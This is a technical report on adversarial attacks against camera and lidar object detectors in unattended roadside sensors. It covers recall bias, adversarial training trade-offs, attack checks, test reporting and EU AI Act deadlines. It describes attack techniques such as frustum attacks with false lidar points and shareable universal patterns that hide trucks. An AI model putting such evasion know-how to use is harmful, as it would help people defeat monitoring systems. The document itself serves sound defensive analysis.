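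Abraha, Graham-Knight and colleagues (2025), in *ConvNet-Generated Adversarial Perturbations for Evaluating 3D Object Detection Robustness*, measured which objects suffer most. They inserted a small network into a finished detector, just after the software had summarised the points in each voxel. This network learned to shift the positions so that the detector's loss rose, with penalties for large shifts and for moving everything in one direction. At distances of 10 to 30 metres, the average shift was 0.9 to 2.6 centimetres on the driving dataset KITTI and 0.5 to 1.4 centimetres on nuScenes. The table gives the loss of average precision:

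| Object | SECOND detector, KITTI | CenterPoint detector, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 13.2% | 31.7% |
| Cyclist | 13.9% | Not a separate class |
| Car | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Bus | Not a class | 5.3% |
| Barrier | Not a class | 68.4% |

Abraha and colleagues summarise this by saying that pedestrians and cyclists are three times as vulnerable as larger vehicles. That roughly fits nuScenes, where pedestrians lost 3.6 times as much as cars. On KITTI the ratio is above 80, but it means little because cars lost almost nothing. Pedestrians lost more than cars on both datasets, probably because a small object returns few points, so each point matters more.

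Size and point count can't fully explain the losses. Barriers are not especially small, yet they lost the most, perhaps because they are thin. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that detectors trained on Waymo, a dataset with richer spatial detail, were still very sensitive to altered points, and that robustness was low even for objects close to the vehicle.

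The shifts in the study by Abraha and colleagues are as small as ordinary measurement errors, but they are coordinated to raise a detector's loss, and an attacker would have to make them inside the software. The study tested only undefended detectors, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training would improve pedestrian detection. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis* recommends adding adversarial point clouds to the training data. *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information* (2024) did this in a planned order as part of a larger defence, which improved the performance of three KITTI detectors when points were added, dropped or shifted. These tests also changed the data rather than the physical scene.

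### Camera and lidar together

A device with two sensors might be harder to fool, since an attacker who alters one leaves the other intact. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with a camera and a lidar on Waymo driving scenes in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*. They turned the lidar point cloud into a depth map and combined it with the camera image in the YOLOv4 detector in two ways. Early fusion stacks the depth map on the colour channels at the input. Late fusion processes the camera and lidar data separately and joins their features near the end.

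Adding a second sensor helped before any adversarial training. Without an attack, early fusion had 36.1% mAP and late fusion 35.0%, compared with 32.2% for the camera alone and 23.8% for the lidar alone. The fused detectors also withstood attacks on a single sensor better than a detector that used only that sensor.

Adversarial training on one sensor removed much of this advantage. The researchers allowed changes of 2 brightness steps in the picture or 0.3 metres in the position of each lidar point, and in some versions limited the changes to the boxes around cars.

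| Attacks used to train the early-fusion detector | mAP on unaltered data |
|---|---|
| None | 36.1% |
| Whole picture | 20.0% |
| All lidar points | 30.1% |
| Only lidar points inside car boxes | 33.8% |

After training on attacks on the whole picture, early fusion was less robust even to those attacks, except at budgets so large that every detector failed. It also became much more vulnerable to lidar attacks. Training on lidar attacks likewise made it more vulnerable to picture attacks, though the effect was weaker. One plausible reason is that the network learns to give less weight to the sensor attacked in training, and so depends more on the other.

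Training on simultaneous attacks on both sensors reduced these side effects but made the detector only slightly more robust. Confining the training attacks to the car boxes almost always worked better, even in tests where the attacker could alter everything. Wang and colleagues concluded that training on attacks on every pixel makes a detector too cautious, and in one of their examples the box around a car is far too large. Their evidence is limited because they tested on 202 frames and trained with single-step attacks, which can fail in the ways described earlier for classifiers.

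Later attacks further weakened the case for a second sensor. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack, which adds false lidar points that are consistent with the unaltered camera image. A camera measures direction but not distance, so a car in the image could be anywhere within a pyramid-shaped region that widens away from the lens. If the real car is 20 metres away and the attacker puts false points at 30 metres in the same direction, those points still match the image. The attack's developers tested it on five fusion models, which combined the sensors in three different ways, and on three lidar-only detectors.

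One object can also deceive two sensors at once. Gupta and Passerone cite a 2021 study that used 3D-printed objects to attack camera and lidar together, and they also cite a patch that hid people from both ordinary and infrared detectors. A second sensor added to the camera beside the track is therefore most useful if it measures something the attacker would have to falsify separately. A radar's distance measurement could contradict the false points at 30 metres, provided that the software compares the two distances and stores the disagreement instead of averaging them.

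## What robust accuracy says about the reliability of an unattended sensor

Robust accuracy is measured on test images that have all been attacked. Users of an unattended sensor's data need to know how many real events are missing from the record and whether those events differ from the recorded ones. This depends on robust accuracy, but also on how often attacks occur, how rare the events are, and whether errors repeat across frames and devices.

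### Errors that leave no record

The camera beside the track stores one line per detected vehicle and deletes the picture. If the network mislabels a truck as a car, the line still shows when a vehicle passed, and an investigator can compare it with other evidence. If the network misses the truck, there is no line, so an investigator can't tell from the record whether no trucks passed in a given hour or the network missed them all.

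Nobody can calculate recall from the stored data alone, because the record doesn't contain the number of missed trucks. If the device kept a picture with each detection, a reviewer could work out what share of the detections is correct, but still couldn't calculate recall.

The misses bias every count made from the data. Suppose 10,000 trucks pass each month and the network's recall is 0.96. The network records 9,600 trucks, and an analyst who knows the recall can divide by 0.96 to recover the true count. Then drivers start using a pattern that always hides a truck, and a year later 20% of the trucks carry it. The network now records 7,680 trucks, and the same correction gives 8,000. The analyst reports that traffic has fallen by a fifth, although it hasn't changed. Collecting data for longer makes the estimate look more precise but doesn't correct the error.

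The missing trucks are also a biased sample, because drivers with something to hide have the most reason to use the pattern. The record may therefore include nearly all ordinary traffic but almost none of the traffic that matters. If the manufacturer later retrains the network on stored detections, the training set will lack the trucks that the network can't detect.

To measure the loss, the operator needs information that doesn't come from the network. For example, an axle counter in the track could trigger the camera, and the device could keep the pictures from 300 randomly chosen triggers a month for people to check. If 1% of passages carry a working pattern, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. The sample would include three on average, enough to raise suspicion but too few to estimate the share accurately.

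### When the hardened model reports more

Adversarial training usually lowers recall on normal passages and raises it on attacked ones. Let a be the share of passages under attack. Overall recall is then

(1 − a) · (recall on normal passages) + a · (recall on attacked passages)

As an illustration, suppose an ordinary model has a recall of 0.96 on normal passages and 0 on attacked ones, and a hardened model has 0.94 and 0.74. The table shows how many of 10,000 passages each model would record on average:

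| Share of passages under attack | Ordinary model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,600 | 9,400 |
| 1% | 9,504 | 9,380 |
| 2.6% | 9,350 | 9,348 |
| 5% | 9,120 | 9,300 |
| 20% | 7,680 | 9,000 |

The hardened model reports more once 0.74a exceeds 0.02(1 − a), which happens when a is above 0.02/0.76, or about 2.6%. In general, if adversarial training costs c in recall on normal passages and gains g on attacked ones, the break-even share is c/(c + g). It changes a good deal with the assumptions:

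| Assumption | Loss c | Gain g | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 0.02 | 0.74 | 2.6% |
| The ordinary model keeps a recall of 0.30 under attack | 0.02 | 0.44 | 4.3% |
| The hardened model has only 0.40 under attack | 0.02 | 0.40 | 4.8% |
| The hardened model has only 0.86 on normal passages | 0.10 | 0.74 | 11.9% |
| The hardened model has 0.72 on normal passages and 0.45 under attack | 0.24 | 0.45 | 34.8% |

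Almost halving the gain raises the break-even share by about two percentage points, while a larger loss on normal passages raises it much more. The loss in the last row is plausible, since Zhang and Wang's multi-task detector lost 24 points of clean mAP, although mAP and recall are different measures. Fog or a new season can also change the loss.

If the attacker uses a patch that defeats both models, the gain is zero and the hardened model records fewer passages at every share. The figure of 0.74 applies only to attacks like those in the test.

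Maximising the total number of recorded passages may also be the wrong goal. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 trucks carry contraband and half of these use the pattern, so 1% of all passages are under attack. The ordinary model records 96 of the 200 contraband trucks and the hardened model records 168, even though the hardened model records 124 fewer trucks overall. A customs officer should therefore choose the hardened model, while a road planner should choose the ordinary one for the same camera and traffic.

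### False alarms when trucks are rare

A camera on a remote track that analyses one frame per second processes 86,400 frames a day, most of which show an empty road. Suppose ten trucks pass, each visible in one frame, and the ordinary model reports a truck in 0.1% of the empty frames. The day's record contains about 86 false detections and 9.6 real ones, so only 10% of the detections are correct.

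If the hardened model has a false alarm rate of 0.2%, it produces about 173 false detections and 9.4 real ones, and the share of detections that are correct drops to 5%. A tenth of a percentage point in the false alarm rate matters more here than two points of recall. Lowering the confidence threshold to recover the lost recall would add more false alarms.

An analyst could subtract the expected 86 false alarms from the total, but only if the false alarm rate is stable. If moving shadows on a windy day raise it from 0.10% to 0.12%, the record will contain 17 more false detections, which is more than the number of real trucks. A benchmark where every picture shows an object cannot measure this rate or how it changes.

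### Why more frames may not help

A truck usually stays in view for several frames. If each frame gave an independent chance of 0.74 to detect an attacked truck, three frames would raise recall to

1 − (1 − 0.74)³ = 0.98

But all three frames show the same truck with the same pattern, so the misses may not be independent. In drive-by tests, Eykholt and colleagues found that one set of stickers fooled a classifier in most frames of a video. In the extreme case, if 26% of the patterns fool the detector in every frame and the rest in none, recall stays at 0.74 however many frames the camera takes.

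Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose 13% of attacked trucks carry a pattern that defeats every frame, and errors on the other trucks are independent between frames. For single-frame recall to be the same 0.74, the network must detect each of the other trucks with probability 0.85 per frame. Recall over three frames is then 0.87 × (1 − 0.15³), or about 0.87, and further frames add almost nothing. If the software reports a truck whenever the network detects one in any frame, extra frames also add false alarms.

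The same problem affects a whole network of cameras. If 1,000 attacked trucks pass and the errors are independent, the cameras record about 740 of them, give or take 14. If all the cameras run the same weights and all the drivers use the same pattern, the cameras may record nearly all the trucks or nearly none. The average over many possible patterns may still be 740, but the operator's data come from only the one pattern in use.

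The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes universal perturbations in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A universal perturbation is a single change that causes errors on most images it is added to, and it also carries over to other network architectures. A driver who finds a pattern that works can therefore share it with others.

Installing different networks at different sites makes the sensors less likely to fail together, if the networks really differ. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* tested this on 1,000 driving photographs by computing a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 16/255 against one Faster R-CNN detector and running the altered images through other models.

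| Model | Backbone | Clean mAP | mAP under the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, the one attacked | ResNet-50 | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 2.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 30.3% | 7.5% |
| RetinaNet | PVT, a transformer | 29.8% | 12.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin, a transformer | 31.8% | 17.0% |

The two detectors with the same backbone failed together, although the rest of their design differed. Changing the backbone helped much more than changing the detector type, but even the best model lost almost half of its mAP to an attack computed on another model. A buyer who wants varied devices should ask which backbone each one uses, since two products with different names may share one.

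### Smaller networks on the device

Developers often test a network on a server and then compress it for the device. One common method is quantisation, which stores weights and intermediate values as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. A network with ten million weights then needs 10 or 5 megabytes instead of 40.

According to NIST, quantised models inherit the original model's vulnerabilities and gain new ones, because lower precision can amplify errors. Suppose a layer rounds its values to the nearest tenth. If an attack raises a value from 0.149 to 0.151, the rounded value rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so the next layer receives a change of 0.1 instead of 0.002. Rounding can also remove a change. If an attack raises a value from 0.11 to 0.14, the rounded value stays at 0.1. Which effect is stronger depends on the network and has to be measured.

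NIST gives no figure for the loss. In the radar study by Wickramasinghe and colleagues, compression lowered accuracy under PGD by little more than one percentage point. But that result comes from one network and one attack, and 4-bit arithmetic rounds sixteen times as coarsely as 8-bit arithmetic over the same range.

Quantisation also makes testing harder, because rounding masks the gradients that PGD needs. Testers can get around this by using BPDA, or by computing the attack on the full-precision network and transferring it to the quantised one. An attacker who has the manufacturer's original model can do the same.

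NIST advises organisations that deploy quantised models to monitor them continuously. For a camera that deletes its pictures, this means keeping a random sample of frames or sending a technician to the site with test patterns.

### Checks that look for an attack

Software can also test each input for signs of an attack. If it finds any, the device can abstain by storing "uncertain, 14:02" with the picture instead of a normal result. The truck remains unidentified, but anyone reading the records can see that, whereas they would not notice a wrong result.

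*Multi-Task Consistency* compares the outputs of an object detector and a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to each object, on the same image. Two results match if they have the same label and overlap enough. If the detector finds four objects, the segmentation model finds five and three of them match, the shares of matching results are 3/4 and 3/5. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of these shares, here 0.67. Software flags the image if the score is below a threshold.

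For one pair of models, the average score was 0.91 on clean images and 0.10 when the attack targeted the detector. The AUC measures how well the score separates clean from attacked images. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A useless check has an AUC of 50%, and the best pairs reached 99.9%. The models in these pairs had similar backbones, and the attack carried over between them but caused different errors in each, so their outputs disagreed. The best pair for detecting an attack is therefore a poor choice for keeping one camera working when another fails.

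The researchers also tried an adaptive attack that rewarded agreement between the two models. It lowered the detector's mAP from 29.8% to 1.2% and the segmentation model's from 19.8% to 2.7%, with an average consistency score of 0.52. The check still had an AUC of 95% when the attack placed a weight of 0.995 on agreement.

An operator can't tell from an AUC alone how many false warnings to expect. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed two normal distributions of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 95% would catch only half of the attacked images at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of the clean ones. Among 10,000 trucks, 100 of them attacked, it would flag 50 attacked trucks and 99 normal ones.

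The check has another weakness on a quiet track. Driving photographs usually show many objects, so an attack on one gives the two models many chances to disagree. If a pattern hides the only truck from both models, both outputs are empty, as they would be for an empty track, so comparing them does not reveal the attack.

For comparison, the researchers applied RobustDet's changeable filters to the Faster R-CNN detector. This raised mAP under attack from 0.2% to 6.2% but lowered clean mAP from 30.2% to 19.8%. For small objects, which include most distant vehicles, mAP under attack was only 2.4%. The hardened detector took up 643 megabytes and processed 11 images per second, while the two models used for the check together took up 350 megabytes and processed 20 images per second. However, the check only flags suspicious images and doesn't identify what they show, which is the detector's job.

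Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, combined several checks for image classifiers in vision sensors. A first network sorts images into clean ones and five types of attack. The software then makes ten slightly altered copies of the image, for example by flipping or blurring it, and measures how much the classifier's answers and internal features vary. A last small network turns these measurements into evidence for each of the six categories and calculates an uncertainty

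u = 6 / (6 + total evidence)

The uncertainty u is 1 when there is no evidence for any category and 0.1 when the evidence totals 54. The device can abstain when u is above a chosen limit.

The first network caught 89.6% of attacked images and wrongly rejected 3.8% of clean ones. If these rates held for the 10,000 trucks, 100 of which are under attack, the software would flag 90 attacked trucks and 376 normal ones. If the device discarded the flagged pictures, it would lose far more normal trucks than adversarial training does in the example above. If it kept them, someone would have to look at 466 pictures. Without an axle counter to detect passing trucks, the software would have to check every frame, which would produce about 3,300 false warnings a day.

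The complete system had an average AUC of 91.8% across the five attack types and 86.5% on a mixture of PGD with rotation and scaling that it had not seen in training. Boughdiri and colleagues did not test printed patterns or attacks designed to evade the checks. They also did not measure speed on small devices, where processing ten extra copies of every image would be a considerable burden.

Checks can be much lighter when the data are not images. Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, studied models that detect anomalies in readings from charging stations and a simulated clean room. Without access to the target model, a PGD attack computed on a substitute network with a budget of 0.21 lowered one model's recall on the charging data from 0.92 to 0.75.

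Checks that compared a model's answers before and after rounding or smoothing the readings mostly had poor F1 scores, a measure that combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect check. On the charging data, none scored above 0.52. Methods trained only on unattacked data scored 0.28 to 0.42. A set of decision trees trained on weak adversarial examples scored 0.93 to 0.95 on the charging data and 0.99 on the clean-room data, including under types of attack left out of its training.

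The best checks used about 3% of the processor, took less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and used less than 0.00004 kilowatt-hours (144 joules) of energy. Using 144 joules in a ten-thousandth of a second would require more than a megawatt, so the energy figure must cover many readings, and a battery designer would need the figure for one. Meskini and colleagues didn't attack the checks directly, and their models read 6 or 11 values at a time, compared with thousands of pixels in an image.

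Developers have good reason to doubt checks that have been tested only against attacks aimed at the main model. NIST cites a study in which researchers bypassed ten such checks, and a theoretical result that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. Checks may still be useful, but a developer can't expect them to avoid the difficulty that limits adversarial training.

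Sending uncertain cases to people can uncover attacks that nobody planned for. NIST describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that passes uncertain images to security analysts. Among 4,600 such images, researchers found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the page without using any optimisation. The analysts had to deal with 46 images for every attack, and the sample excluded attacks that the detector had confidently accepted. An operator who also sends people a few randomly chosen frames has a chance of finding those too.

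### What a test report should state

A single robust accuracy figure leaves out most of what the calculations above require. For the camera beside the track, a useful report would contain the following:

| Item | What the tester should state |
|---|---|
| Model | The compressed network as installed, with its preprocessing, threshold and added checks |
| Attacks | Their names and settings, and whether the tester recomputed them against this network and its checks |
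| Budgets | The norm and size of digital changes, and the dimensions and distance of printed patterns |
| Recall | Separate figures for each class on normal and attacked passages, with the number of passages |
| False alarms | The number per day at a real site |
| Repeated errors | The share of attacked passages that the camera missed in every frame, and the results on other devices |
| Field conditions | Site, season, light, weather and range of distances |
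| Date | When the test took place and which versions of the attacks it used |

Recall has to be reported separately for each class because an average can hide a class that the network almost always misses. NIST also warns that optimising a model for robustness can make its results less fair. In a sensor, this could mean that the network detects common vehicles more reliably under attack than rare ones.

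The tester needs the most passages to estimate the small loss of recall on normal traffic. Suppose the tester observes recalls of 0.96 and 0.94, each on a separate set of 1,000 normal passages. The difference of 0.02 has a margin of error of about 0.019, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.039, and the break-even share anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. Running both models on the same passages usually narrows this range. Estimating the break-even share requires less precision in the recall under attack. With only 50 attacked passages, that recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.86, but the break-even share would vary only from 3.1% to 2.3%.

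The date of a robust accuracy score matters because a better attack can lower the score without any change to the network, as happened with MeanSparse. NIST notes that papers on defences often use different assumptions and methods, so their results can't be compared. It recommends that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it, and that they report accuracy and robustness together so readers can see whether a gain in one came with a loss in the other.

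Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, propose scoring defences on whether they work in real time, adapt to new threats, give understandable results and use few resources. They designed the score for vehicles and robots, where perception errors pass into planning and control with little human oversight. For an unattended sensor, resource use should probably count for more and speed for less, since the camera can often take several seconds to analyse a picture.

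### NIST's assessment and the EU AI Act

NIST lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, as three classes of defence that have proved resilient. It notes that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data and requires a lot of computation, and warns that for models that combine several kinds of data, the computation may become prohibitive as the number of combinations grows. NIST concludes that building models that resist evasion and stay accurate remains an open problem, and suggests that organisations that rely on models in high-stakes settings may need safeguards beyond adversarial testing.

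In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, summarises the duty as keeping these systems accurate, robust and secure and protecting them against errors, bias and misuse. As evidence, it lists documented accuracy, error rates and limits, and robustness test reports for difficult or imperfect conditions. A report with the items in the table above would supply much of this evidence.

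It is harder to say how much robustness is enough. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues interpret robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. They find shortcomings in the Act's provisions and aim to help with the standards, benchmarks and measurement methods meant to make Article 15 workable.

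The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, and according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the changes took effect on 27 July. Another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new start dates:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
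|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in products that EU product rules already cover | 2 August 2028 |

The deadline for the first group was previously 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, this group includes certain systems for law enforcement and critical infrastructure, while the second includes systems in machinery and medical devices. The date for a sensor therefore depends on its use. A camera that helps police identify suspects could fall into the first group, but the same camera would probably not be a high-risk system if it were used to count deer.
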